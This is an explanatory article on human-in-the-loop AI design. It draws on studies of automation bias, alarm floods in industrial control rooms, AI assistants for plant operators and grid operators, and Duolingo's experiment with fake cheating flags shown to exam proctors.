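# Human-in-the-loop design for production AI

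## How flags, suggestions and automated decisions differ

Human-in-the-loop design means building an AI system so that a person takes part in its decisions. Much of the AI in production (daily operational use) works this way. The software marks a reading as abnormal, proposes a diagnosis or gives a score, and a person, called the operator, decides what to do about it. An operator can have any job, such as nurse, programmer or judge.

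Designers keep people in the loop because AI systems make mistakes, people can catch some of them, and somebody has to answer for the result. How many mistakes people catch depends a good deal on what the software gives the operator and what happens if the operator does nothing.

### One task done four ways

A company might receive 10,000 invoices a month, of which about 100 are faulty because a supplier has billed twice or charged for goods that never came. A clerk checks the invoices using AI software, which the company can set up in four ways.

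The software can flag an anomaly by putting a red mark beside an invoice that looks unusual. The mark doesn't indicate whether there is an error, so the clerk compares the invoice with the order to work out what, if anything, is wrong.

The system can suggest a decision, such as "Reject: duplicate of an invoice paid on 3 March", which the clerk may accept, change or refuse. This is quicker, but the clerk can now agree with one click, while disagreeing still takes an investigation.

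The software can act unless someone stops it. For example, it might send a rejection at five o'clock unless a clerk cancels it. The clerk can still overrule the software, but doing nothing counts as approval, so if the clerk is off sick, every rejection goes out without review.

Or it can act alone, in which case the clerk learns about the rejection from a log, or from an angry supplier.

Software that acts alone or acts unless stopped makes automated decisions, meaning outputs that take effect without a person approving each case. Flagging can also lead to automated decisions, though they are less visible. If the clerk opens only the invoices with a red mark, the software has in effect approved all the others. Flagging can therefore leave most invoices without human review, even though it looks like the most modest use of AI.

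### Stages and levels of automation

The usual vocabulary for these differences comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offer a way to decide which functions to automate and how far. Their framework splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

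A ten-point scale describes the degree of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. From level 7 up, the computer acts first, and the levels differ in how much the person is told afterwards. At level 10 the person has no part.

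| Arrangement | What the clerk receives | If the clerk does nothing | Place in the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | A mark on an unusual invoice | The invoice waits | Analysis automated, choice left to the clerk |
| Suggestion | A proposed action | The invoice waits | Level 4, or 5 if accepting also sends the rejection |
| Acts unless stopped | A proposed action and a deadline | The rejection goes out | Level 6 |
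| Acts alone | A notice afterwards, or nothing | The rejection has already gone out | Levels 7 to 10 |

The stages are arguably the more useful half of the framework, because a single scale obscures the fact that more automation doesn't always mean less human control. The flagging software, for example, automates the reading of all 10,000 invoices but leaves every rejection to the clerk. The levels also describe only formal authority. If a clerk clicks "accept" on every suggestion, the system is formally at level 5 but in practice operates close to level 7.

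### What a flag is worth

Three numbers describe a flagging system. Sensitivity is the share of faulty cases it flags. The false positive rate is the share of normal cases it flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are faulty, and this is the number the operator experiences.

Suppose the invoice software has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Of the 100 faulty invoices it flags 90 and misses 10. Of the 9,900 sound ones it flags 5%, which is 495. The clerk therefore gets 585 flags, of which 90 are real, and the positive predictive value is 90/585, or about 15%. In general:

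positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

where the base rate is the share of all cases that are faulty, here 1%.

In this example, 85% of the flags are wrong even though the software is working as specified. Its 5% false positive rate is the share of sound invoices it flags, not the share of its flags that are wrong. Most of the flags are wrong because faulty invoices are rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 invoices were faulty, the same software would raise 1,350 flags and two thirds of them would be right. If only 10 were faulty, fewer than 2% of the flags would be right. A vendor who tested the software on equal numbers of faulty and sound invoices could truthfully report that 95% of its flags were right.

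Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false flags when the event it looks for is rare. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) gives the example of a detector for authors who break a publisher's rules on AI. When 5% of authors break the rules, it flags 800 of 1,000 rule-breakers and 190 of 19,000 authors who complied, so about four in five of its flags are correct. If only 1% broke the rules, the same detector would flag 160 rule-breakers and 198 authors who complied. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* likewise points out that even a sensitive car system with a low false-alarm rate will mostly warn of collisions that were never going to happen.

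Designers can reduce false flags by requiring stronger evidence before the software raises one, but the software will then miss more real problems. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, designers typically accept more false flags instead, because they assume that a miss is worse than a false flag. This reasoning is flawed because it assumes that operators will respond to flags in the same way however much evidence the software requires.

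A clerk who has checked a hundred flags and found about fifteen faults will reasonably expect the next flag to be false. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding main task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they responded only some of the time to alarms that were often false.

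Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested lower, more realistic rates of true alarms. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant and could not check whether an alarm was true. They came to respond to about 16% of alarms when one in ten was real, and to nearly all when seven or nine in ten were. Ignoring unreliable alarms was sensible there because a wrong response lost as many points as a right one earned, but it would be much less sensible where a miss means an undetected cancer.

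In the second experiment, participants could check each alarm against other data, and they ignored far fewer alarms. They still ignored few when checking took more effort, although the workload from other tasks made a difference. The invoice clerk can likewise check any flag by opening the invoice. A positive predictive value of 15% is still fifteen times better than picking invoices at random, and 585 checks find 90 of the 100 faults. The system can work well if checking takes little effort and the clerk has time for it. Otherwise the likely result is alert fatigue, a decline in attention to alerts because too many are false or unimportant.

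People have the opposite expectation about the unflagged invoices. Only 10 of the 9,415 are faulty, roughly one in 940, so hardly anyone would keep searching them for long.

### Four outcomes of advice

A suggestion can be right or wrong, and the operator can follow it or reject it.

| | Operator follows it | Operator rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct result | Under-reliance |
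| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Operator catches the error |

Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring machine advice that is right. Automation bias means giving automated output too much weight. It includes errors of commission, where the operator follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where the operator misses a problem because they take the lack of a flag to mean that nothing is wrong.

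An override is an operator's decision that differs from the AI's suggestion or score. Both cells in the right-hand column are overrides, so an override rate alone is very weak evidence of whether the operator is doing a good job.

Trust calibration means matching how far operators rely on a system to how reliable it is, both overall and in each kind of case. Suppose the software's suggestions to pay or reject are right 90% of the time, and a clerk accepts 90% of them, choosing at random which to refuse. The clerk's reliance matches the software's reliability overall, but of every 100 suggestions, the clerk accepts 81 right ones and 9 wrong ones, and refuses 9 right ones and 1 wrong one. The final decisions are right 82% of the time, compared with 90% if the clerk had accepted every suggestion. To improve on the software, the clerk has to know where it is weak. If it is good at spotting duplicates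 and poor with foreign currencies, a well-calibrated clerk accepts its suggestions about duplicates and checks the currency conversions.

Measuring automation bias takes care, because an operator who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake alone. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, therefore asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images twice, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. They counted automation bias only where wrong AI advice overturned a correct answer, and found a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

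Reliance on numerical advice can be measured more finely by the weight of advice, which is the distance an operator moves from the first estimate toward the advice, divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. An operator who starts at 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 46 has a weight of 6/20, or 0.3. Rosbach and colleagues note that people on average move only about 30% of the way toward outside advice, although moving halfway would generally be rational if the advice is independent and well meant. Under-reliance is therefore common too, and a design that only makes operators more suspicious may replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

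The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations proposed by an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

### The simulated-flight experiment

The classic evidence on automation bias comes from aviation research that predates modern AI. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports the main figures, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of an experiment with the same design and error rates.

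Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

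The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. It gave no prompt on six of them, and students with the aid missed 41% of these, compared with 3% for students who had only the instruments. On the other six, it gave a wrong directive that the instruments contradicted, and students followed about 65% of these directives. Only one student followed none of the six, two followed one, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

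Simple overtrust does not explain this well, because the students with the aid underestimated its reliability. They put it at about 81%, when it was 94% both for announcing events and for giving correct directives. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried some remedies. Adding a second crew member made no measurable difference, and neither did putting the word "Verify" beside every directive. Teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

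Professional pilots did not do obviously better than the students, who had little at stake in a laboratory and used an aid that failed on 12% of events, which is worse than most cockpit equipment. Aviation Today describes simulator trials in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, but then said in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

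### Two standards of success

The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true for the events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, however, the students with the aid gave more correct responses (88.7 against 83.7), according to Skitka's NASA report.

One standard is that a person working with a machine should do no worse than the person alone. The students with the aid met this standard comfortably on average but fell far short of it on the twelve events where the aid was wrong. The other standard is that the person and machine together should do better than the machine alone. The aid alone was right on 88 events, and the students barely improved on that. Based on the averages in the report, they corrected between five and six of the aid's twelve errors but made about five new ones on events it had got right.

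In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone define augmentation as a human-AI pair outperforming the person alone, and synergy as the pair outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone. Pooling many experiments, they found augmentation on average but no synergy. Their *AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeats the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies and extract data, and covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Pairs outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, pairs performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI.

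These averages cover very different tasks, and few of the experiments tested the AI alone, so the averages are not conclusive for any particular case. But they are a reason not to assume that adding a person to a good system improves it. Results were better where people and AI divided the work, which gives some support to deferral, a rule by which the system handles some cases itself and passes the others to a person. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that pattern as exploratory, however, and other features of the experiments may explain it.

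The right standard depends on whether the software could decide alone. If the company could let it reject invoices by itself, the fair test is whether the clerk and the software together do better than the software alone, because the clerk's time should improve the result. If a person must decide anyway, because the law requires it or because somebody has to be answerable, the person should at least do no worse with the software than without it.

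### Bainbridge's ironies

Both standards take the person's ability as given. An experiment that lasts an afternoon has to make that assumption, but a company that installs software for ten years should not. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about process plants and flight decks where automatic control handled normal operation and an operator stood by for trouble.

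Bainbridge started from the observation that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is often the rare and difficult part. Taking over a plant by hand requires skill that fades without use, so an experienced operator may have lost it after years of watching a screen. Operators also take over when something has gone wrong, and they then need more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Researchers now call this loss of skill deskilling, and there is recent evidence of it from colonoscopy.

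Bainbridge was no more hopeful about monitoring. Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. And if a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, it is odd to ask the operator to check its decisions. She called this "an impossible task". That description fits a fast-moving plant better than it fits the invoice clerk, who has time to look up the original order, though it fits the clerk too if the quota leaves ten seconds per invoice.

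Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Reliability may even make them worse. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice at plants where that idea sounded laughable.

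## Alarm overload and AI assistants in industrial control rooms

The plant operators Bainbridge wrote about usually learned of trouble from an alarm, the simplest kind of anomaly flag. One alarm is easy to handle, but a single fault can set off hundreds. Several research groups are now building AI assistants to help operators manage them.

### How a plant alarm works

A sensor measures a value such as the pressure in a tank, and the control system compares each reading with a limit that engineers have set. When a reading crosses the limit, a buzzer sounds and a line flashes on a screen with the time and the alarm's name and priority. The operator acknowledges the alarm, which silences it, and then has to find the cause and act. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a body within the Institution of Chemical Engineers, defines an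 alarm as indicating a problem that requires operator action. A message that needs no response therefore shouldn't be an alarm, but plants have many alarms of this kind.

Engineers set alarm limits so that the alarm sounds before protective equipment takes over. In *OperAItor* (2026), a framework for running chemical processes with language-model agents, the alarm comes first, an interlock (an automatic safety device) acts if conditions get worse, and the plant stops if they get worse still. The alarm gives the operator a chance to correct the problem before the interlock is needed, but acknowledging the alarm doesn't change anything in the plant.

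Readings fluctuate, so engineers also set a margin. A high-pressure alarm with a limit of 10 bar and a margin of 0.3 bar turns on at 10 bar and turns off only below 9.7. Without the margin, a pressure hovering around 10 bar would turn the alarm on and off repeatedly, which engineers call chattering.

One fault can set off many alarms because each alarm depends on one reading and the readings depend on one another. Suppose a cooling pump stops. Flows fall, temperatures rise in everything the pump was cooling, and pressures rise with them. If 40 readings each cross a warning limit and a danger limit, the failure sets off 80 alarms. If ten of those alarms chatter, turning on five times each, the total rises to 120 activations.

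Unlike the false flags on the clerk's invoices, all 120 alarms are true, because the readings did cross their limits. But nearly all of them are consequences of one broken pump, and a high positive predictive value doesn't help much when the operator has to find the one alarm that explains the rest.

### The Milford Haven explosion

The best-known alarm flood happened on 24 July 1994 at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. That morning an electrical storm disturbed several parts of the refinery, including the cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. An explosion followed about five hours later. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its full investigation report in 1997.

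A control valve on the outlet of a vessel stayed shut while the control system showed it as open, according to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the regulator's short summary. Pumps kept sending liquid hydrocarbons into the vessel. Once it was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, where the refinery burned off waste gas. The flare system could not cope with so much liquid. A pipe at the flare drum broke and released about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour, which ignited about 110 metres away and exploded at 1.23 pm. The accident injured 26 people, none seriously.

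In the 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, too fast for anyone to read, let alone investigate.

HSE also found that the control panel graphics did not give operators the overview of the whole process that they needed. A screen comparing the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it would have shown that the vessel was filling, whatever the valve indicator showed. The investigators recommended displays of this kind.

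Reducing the number of alarms would not have opened the valve. HSE also criticised poor maintenance, a modification that the refinery had made without assessing its consequences, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The trouble had begun hours before the last 11 minutes, so an assistant that only managed the final flood of alarms would probably have come too late. One that detected the mismatch between flow in and flow out could have helped much earlier.

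### Why the target is one alarm every ten minutes

The usual targets for alarm systems come from EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and ISA-18.2, an American standard from the International Society of Automation. The IChemE Safety Centre took the targets below from the third edition of the guide and the 2016 version of ISA-18.2. The latest edition of the guide is the fourth, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The last column comes from HPOG's *Alarm handling*, an undated briefing note on human performance in the oil and gas industry, which compares the recommendations with actual averages in several industries.

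| Measure | Target | Poor | Actual averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms per ten minutes, on average | About 1 | More than 2 | 5 to 9 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 | 180 to 350 |
| Share of alarms with high priority | About 5% | | 35% |

The first target is based on the ten minutes or so an operator needs to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the reading start to recover. One alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day, therefore fills the operator's time. At two every ten minutes, the backlog grows by six alarms an hour. HPOG puts the actual daily average at 1,200 in oil and gas and 2,000 in power generation.

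By the same reasoning, ten alarms in ten minutes would take 100 minutes to handle properly. The guidance defines anything above this rate as a flood, which ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes, and recommends that a plant spend less than 1% of its time in one. During a flood the operator has to choose which alarms to deal with, so priorities matter, but they help little if a third of all alarms are high priority. At Milford Haven the rate was about 125 alarms per operator in ten minutes, more than twelve times the flood threshold.

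These targets are rules of thumb for large process plants with a central control room, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust them. Many plants copy them straight into their performance reports, according to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering.

Engineers can remove much of the overload at little cost and without AI. They can start by finding and fixing "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often for no good reason. If that isn't enough, they can go through the whole list of alarms and ask what each one is for, a process called alarm rationalisation.

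### How an anomaly score becomes a flag

Rationalisation removes useless alarms, but each remaining alarm still depends on a single reading. Machine learning can detect unusual combinations of readings even when each reading is within its limits.

Suppose a control system reports that a vessel's outlet valve is 60% open. Engineers train a model on records of normal running to estimate each reading from the others. The software then divides the gap between each real reading and its estimate by the model's usual error for that reading.

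| Reading | Estimate | Measured | Usual error | Gap divided by usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet flow (cubic metres an hour) | 50 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Liquid level (%) | 55 | 58 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Pressure (bar) | 8.0 | 8.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The software can average the squares of the numbers in the last column to get one anomaly score: (16 + 4 + 1)/3 = 7. In normal running the score would be around 1. If the engineers have set the threshold at 5, a score of 7 raises a flag. This flag comes before the ordinary alarms, which might not sound until the flow fell to 30 or the level reached 80%. The software can also show that the outlet flow contributed most to the score, which gives the operator a place to start looking.

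Arithmetic determines the score but not the threshold, which someone has to choose. Suppose the software calculates a score every minute, or 1,440 times a day, and a slow blockage raises the score by 0.1 a minute from a starting value of 1.

| Threshold | Share of normal scores above it | False flags | Time to flag the blockage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | About 14 a day | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 0.1% | About 10 a week | 40 minutes |
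| 8 | 0.01% | About 1 a week | 70 minutes |

As with the invoices, a higher threshold raises fewer false flags but misses more faults, and here it also delays the true flags. If the blockage stopped getting worse when the score reached 4, only the lowest threshold would catch it. Twenty such detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, would raise 288 false flags a day, twice the target for all alarms combined. Adding anomaly detection to an overloaded control room may therefore make the overload worse.

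Real detectors miss faults and raise false alarms. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) tests a detector on recorded attacks on a water-treatment test plant. The detector raised no alarm during the first attack, in which the attackers opened a valve for nearly 16 minutes to make a tank overflow. Another alarm came after one attack had ended and 15 seconds before the recorded start of the next. The paper counts it as a false positive for the earlier attack and a correct detection of the later one, because the readings that triggered it included those from the sensor under attack. Counting it as a correct detection seems generous, since an attack can't trigger an alarm before it begins, unless the recorded start time is wrong.

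### From flags to causes and suggestions

In the pump example, an operator would like to see one line, "cooling pump stopped", with the other alarms folded underneath. To group alarms this way, software has to work out which ones cause which. *LMT* (2026) presents a statistical method that infers causes from written alarm records, and applies it to 97 alarms from one week on a factory machine that moves parts between trays. The messages usually name the part of the machine and what went wrong with it.

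There were only 97 because the machine often stops after an alarm and operators fix the problem before it runs again. A refinery can't stop for every alarm, so a fault spreads while operators are still working on it, and its alarms are much harder to untangle. Grouping can also cause an error of omission. If a second, unrelated fault occurs during the flood and the software groups its alarms with those of the first, the operator may miss it.

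Some assistants go further and suggest a response. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, describe one for a simulated formaldehyde plant. It estimates how probable each fault is, given the readings, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an action = sum over all possible faults of (value of the action if that is the fault × probability of the fault)

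Suppose the pressure in a tank is falling because either a controller or the nitrogen supply has failed. Adjusting the valve by hand scores 10 points if the controller is at fault and 0 if the supply is. Switching to the backup supply scores 4 points if the controller is at fault and 10 if the supply is. If the controller is 80% likely to be at fault, adjusting the valve has an expected score of 8 and switching has one of 5.2, so the software suggests adjusting the valve. At 50%, the expected scores are 5 and 7, so it suggests switching. The two actions have the same expected score at 62.5%. An operator who sees only the suggestion can't tell whether the software calculated a probability of 63% or 99%, although the case for checking is much stronger at 63%.

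The assistant has a sensible safeguard against errors. A second model, trained by trial and error, calculates an exact setting for the valve or pump. The software shows this setting only if it falls within the first model's range of reasonable values. Otherwise, the software shows just the range and the procedure.

ITEA's *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries*, a 2025 summary of a three-year European research project, reports that AI adoption in these industries remains low and that people who work in them rarely trust it. Four of the project's prototypes, including an anomaly detector and an operator-support system, reached at least level 6 on the nine-point technology readiness scale, and one partner now sells a vibration monitor. The summary gives no figures on how operators performed with these tools.

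### Experiments with simulated plant faults

The experiments on how operators perform with these assistants used simulators, and most of the participants were students. The largest, *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), had 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, who ran the formaldehyde plant. Their average age was 25. The first of four groups had an unsorted alarm list and paper procedures, the second had prioritised alarms, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth also had an AI assistant. The analysis covers 87 of the participants, with 21 to 23 in each group.

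Each participant faced three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. The third was a cooling failure with an alarm flood. Only a worker out in the plant could repair the cooling, so the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

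The assistant detected the fault early, described the possible consequences and gave a list of steps shortened to fit the situation. Comparing the third and fourth groups shows what the assistant added.

| Fault | Significant differences with the AI assistant | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure control failure | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, fewer procedures opened | No significant difference |
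| Nitrogen supply failure | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, more accurate settings | No significant difference |
| Cooling failure with alarm flood | More alarms acknowledged | No significant difference |

The assistant clearly made people faster on the two simpler faults. It made little measurable difference during the alarm flood, when operators most need help. With only 21 people in each of the two groups compared, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate fall in errors, so it doesn't show that the assistant was useless there.

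The only significant reduction in the error rate came during the alarm flood, when the group with prioritised alarms made fewer errors than the group without them (p = 0.034). However, Amazu and colleagues ran more than 80 comparisons, and about one in 20 would reach this level by chance, so the result needs repeating. The evidence for the assistant's effect on speed is much stronger, because the p-values round to zero. Still, a manager with an unsorted alarm list and a limited budget would do well to prioritise the alarms first.

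The main source on workload is Abbas and colleagues, who compared 47 participants with and without the assistant on the same simulator. Their data probably overlap with those of the larger study, so the two papers do not count as independent evidence. People with the assistant reported a lower workload and reacted faster. They scored lower on situational awareness, their grasp of what was happening in the plant, although the paper's abstract reports an increase. Their overall performance was also lower, but the final state of the plant was about the same in both groups. The larger study found better overall performance with the assistant on the first two faults. The results may differ because Abbas and colleagues averaged all three faults.

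Eye-tracking showed that during critical alarms, people with the assistant looked more at its suggestions and less at the written procedures, which suggests why awareness might fall. This saves effort when the suggestion is right, but an operator who then has to take over will know less about the state of the plant.

Neither paper can show how much this matters, because the assistant was rarely wrong. Abbas and colleagues treated its suggested settings as ideal and measured human error by departures from them. Skitka built errors into the aid in the flight simulations, and researchers could do the same in control-room studies by giving the assistant a faulty sensor, such as a valve indicator that shows "open" when the valve is shut.

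Abbas and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on a support system for nuclear plants, in which 32 graduate students made 25% fewer errors and took 25% less time to decide. The results are encouraging, but they too come from students. Experienced operators know their plant better, so they might gain less from an assistant, or they might be better at noticing when it is wrong.

### Choosing between options on the electricity grid

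TenneT, the Dutch electricity transmission operator, has put an AI assistant into a working control room. Operators there have to prevent congestion, which occurs when power lines can't carry all the electricity people want to send through them. They can pay power stations to change their output, or they can switch connections in the network to reroute the current. Switching costs almost nothing, but even 20 switches with two positions each can be set in more than a million ways.

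*GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes software that searches these combinations and recommends switching actions for the next day or later the same day. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) compares such plans on four criteria: the load on the busiest line if any one component fails, how far the network departs from its normal layout, the number of switching actions, and the time spent away from the normal layout.

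With four criteria, there is often no single best plan. Suppose plan A brings the busiest line down to 98% of capacity with one switching action, and plan B brings it to 91% with three. Plan C reaches 92% with four actions, so the software can discard it if it is no better than B on the other criteria. The choice between A and B depends on how much the extra safety margin matters to the operator, who may know that a storm is coming or that a crew is working at one of the substations.

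*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. The tool gives evidence for and against a range of options, whereas most assistants make one recommendation for the operator to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. That is plausible, because an operator choosing between options has to think about how they differ, but the researchers offer it as a reason for the design and give no measurements of operators' choices. The design also suits day-ahead planning better than an alarm flood, in which an operator with only seconds to decide might simply take the first option listed.

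## Exam proctors reviewing AI cheating alerts

The control-room experiments could not show how operators respond to wrong advice, because the assistant was rarely wrong. Duolingo, a language-learning company, deliberately gave its English exam proctors wrong advice, hidden among their ordinary work.

People take the Duolingo English Test online at home, mostly to apply to schools and universities. According to the test's technical manual (Duolingo, 2025), a front camera films the test taker, a second camera films the computer and keyboard, and the software records the screen. Nobody watches live, but trained proctors review the recording afterwards, with AI flagging possible cheating, and decide whether to certify the score.

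A wrong decision can seriously harm the test taker. According to Duolingo's *What are the consequences for violating the rules*, the company can withhold a result, cancel earlier ones, and suspend or permanently block an account, all without a refund.

### How the copy-typing flag works

Copy-typing means transcribing a text, such as a chatbot's answer, instead of composing one. *When Machines Mislead* (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025) describes a model that detects it from keystroke timing. The model analyzes the length of each keypress and the gap before the next one for patterns in short stretches and across the whole answer. Someone composing a sentence will usually stop to think and then type in a burst, while someone copying can keep a steadier rhythm.

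At the threshold used in the experiment, the model flags about 1% of test takers who are not copy-typing. A flag has no effect until a proctor reviews the recording. The proctor is supposed to accept the flag only if the recording contains independent evidence of copying.

An AI cheating alert is an anomaly flag, but it works rather like a suggestion, because it specifies an offence and the proctor accepts or rejects it. It also determines where the proctor looks. The e-Assessment Association's *AI in Test Delivery* describes the system as highlighting particular moments so that reviewers needn't watch hours of video. However, a proctor who opens a clip because the software flagged possible copying may well interpret ordinary fidgeting as a sign of it.

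### Fake flags on honest sessions

For each of two studies, Belzak and colleagues randomly chose 170 sessions in which the model had flagged nothing, proctors had found no misconduct, and no further review had been needed. They added a fake copy-typing flag to each session and sent the sessions to proctors as normal work. The test takers already had their certified scores, so the experiment could not harm them.

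The first study ran from 30 January to 13 February 2025. Duolingo revised its guidelines for proctors on 28 March, and the second study, with new sessions, ran from 15 to 31 July. Proctors rejected 50% of the fake flags under the original guidelines and 71% under the revised ones. These are statistical estimates for a typical proctor, adjusted because some proctors reject more flags than others. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the increase (p = 0.001).

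All of these sessions had already passed a review without a flag, so the 50% acceptance rate in the first study is strong evidence of automation bias. The rate may overstate the bias somewhat, because proctors differ in their judgements and a second proctor would probably have found fault with a few of these sessions even without a flag. The study had no comparison group of sessions reviewed again without a flag to measure this effect.

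### What Duolingo changed in the guidelines

In both versions of the guidelines, Duolingo told proctors to check the relevant part of the video for suspicious behaviour. In the second version, it replaced one sign of copying on the list with another and added an instruction for when the proctor sees nothing suspicious.

| Wording | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| "Irregular Typing Patterns" | Included | Removed |
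| "Unusual Body Movements" | Included | Included |
| "Irregular Eye Movements" | Included | Included |
| "Presence of an external resource" | Absent | Added |
| "Do not apply this signal flag if no suspicious behaviors are observed." | Absent | Added |

Removing irregular typing from the evidence proctors use to confirm a flag makes sense because the model already uses typing to raise the flag. A proctor who notices the odd typing is only seeing the same evidence again.

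Suppose half of all flags are right, so the odds that a flagged person copied are 1 to 1. If a phone is visible in 40% of flagged sessions where the person copied and 1% of those where they didn't, seeing a phone raises the odds to 40 to 1. If nearly every flagged session contains irregular typing, whether or not the person copied, seeing irregular typing leaves the odds at about 1 to 1.

If irregular eye movements appear in 80% of copied sessions and 40% of honest ones, seeing them only doubles the odds that a student copied. *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (2024) notes that people naturally look at arbitrary spots while thinking, and that proctors may judge gaze less consistently than plagiarism. The revised guidelines still count eye movements as evidence, so a proctor who follows the guidelines can uphold a flag on weak evidence.

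In Skitka's flight experiment, putting the word "Verify" beside every directive made no measurable difference. Duolingo's revision may have worked better because it specified what counts as evidence and what to do if there is none. But Duolingo made all the edits at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The edits at least took little work. *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Ortmann Lee, 2026) points out that the company changed neither the model nor the interface.

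### The effect on genuine flags

Proctors also became more sceptical of genuine flags (those the model had actually raised), rejecting 9% of them before the revision and 13% afterwards (p = 0.003). The extra rejections may have cleared honest people or let cheats through. Nobody knows how many did each, because the positive predictive value of genuine flags, the share that were correct, is unknown.

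Out of 1,000 genuine flags, proctors would reject 90 before the revision and 130 after it. The table assumes that proctors reject false flags at the same rates as the fake ones, 50% before the revision and 71% after it.

| False flags among the 1,000 | Extra false flags rejected | Extra true flags rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 100 | 21 | 19 |
| 180 | 38 | 2 |

If 18% of genuine flags were false, better rejection of false flags would explain almost all of the rise, and the revision would have let through almost no additional cheats. If 10% were false, proctors would have cleared 21 more honest people and let 19 more cheats through. That might still be a good trade, since a false accusation can seriously harm someone, but the universities that rely on the scores might disagree.

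To find out, Duolingo would need sessions in which it knows someone copied. Belzak and colleagues suggest that future studies use simulated or confirmed cases of misconduct.

### From fake flags to false accusations

With a false positive rate of 1%, 10,000 honest sessions produce about 100 false flags. If proctors upheld these at the same rate as the fake ones, they would uphold about 50 under the original guidelines and 29 under the revised ones. If the model decided alone, all 100 would stand. Human review therefore prevents many false accusations even when proctors are too trusting, though 29 in 10,000 is a lot for a widely taken exam.

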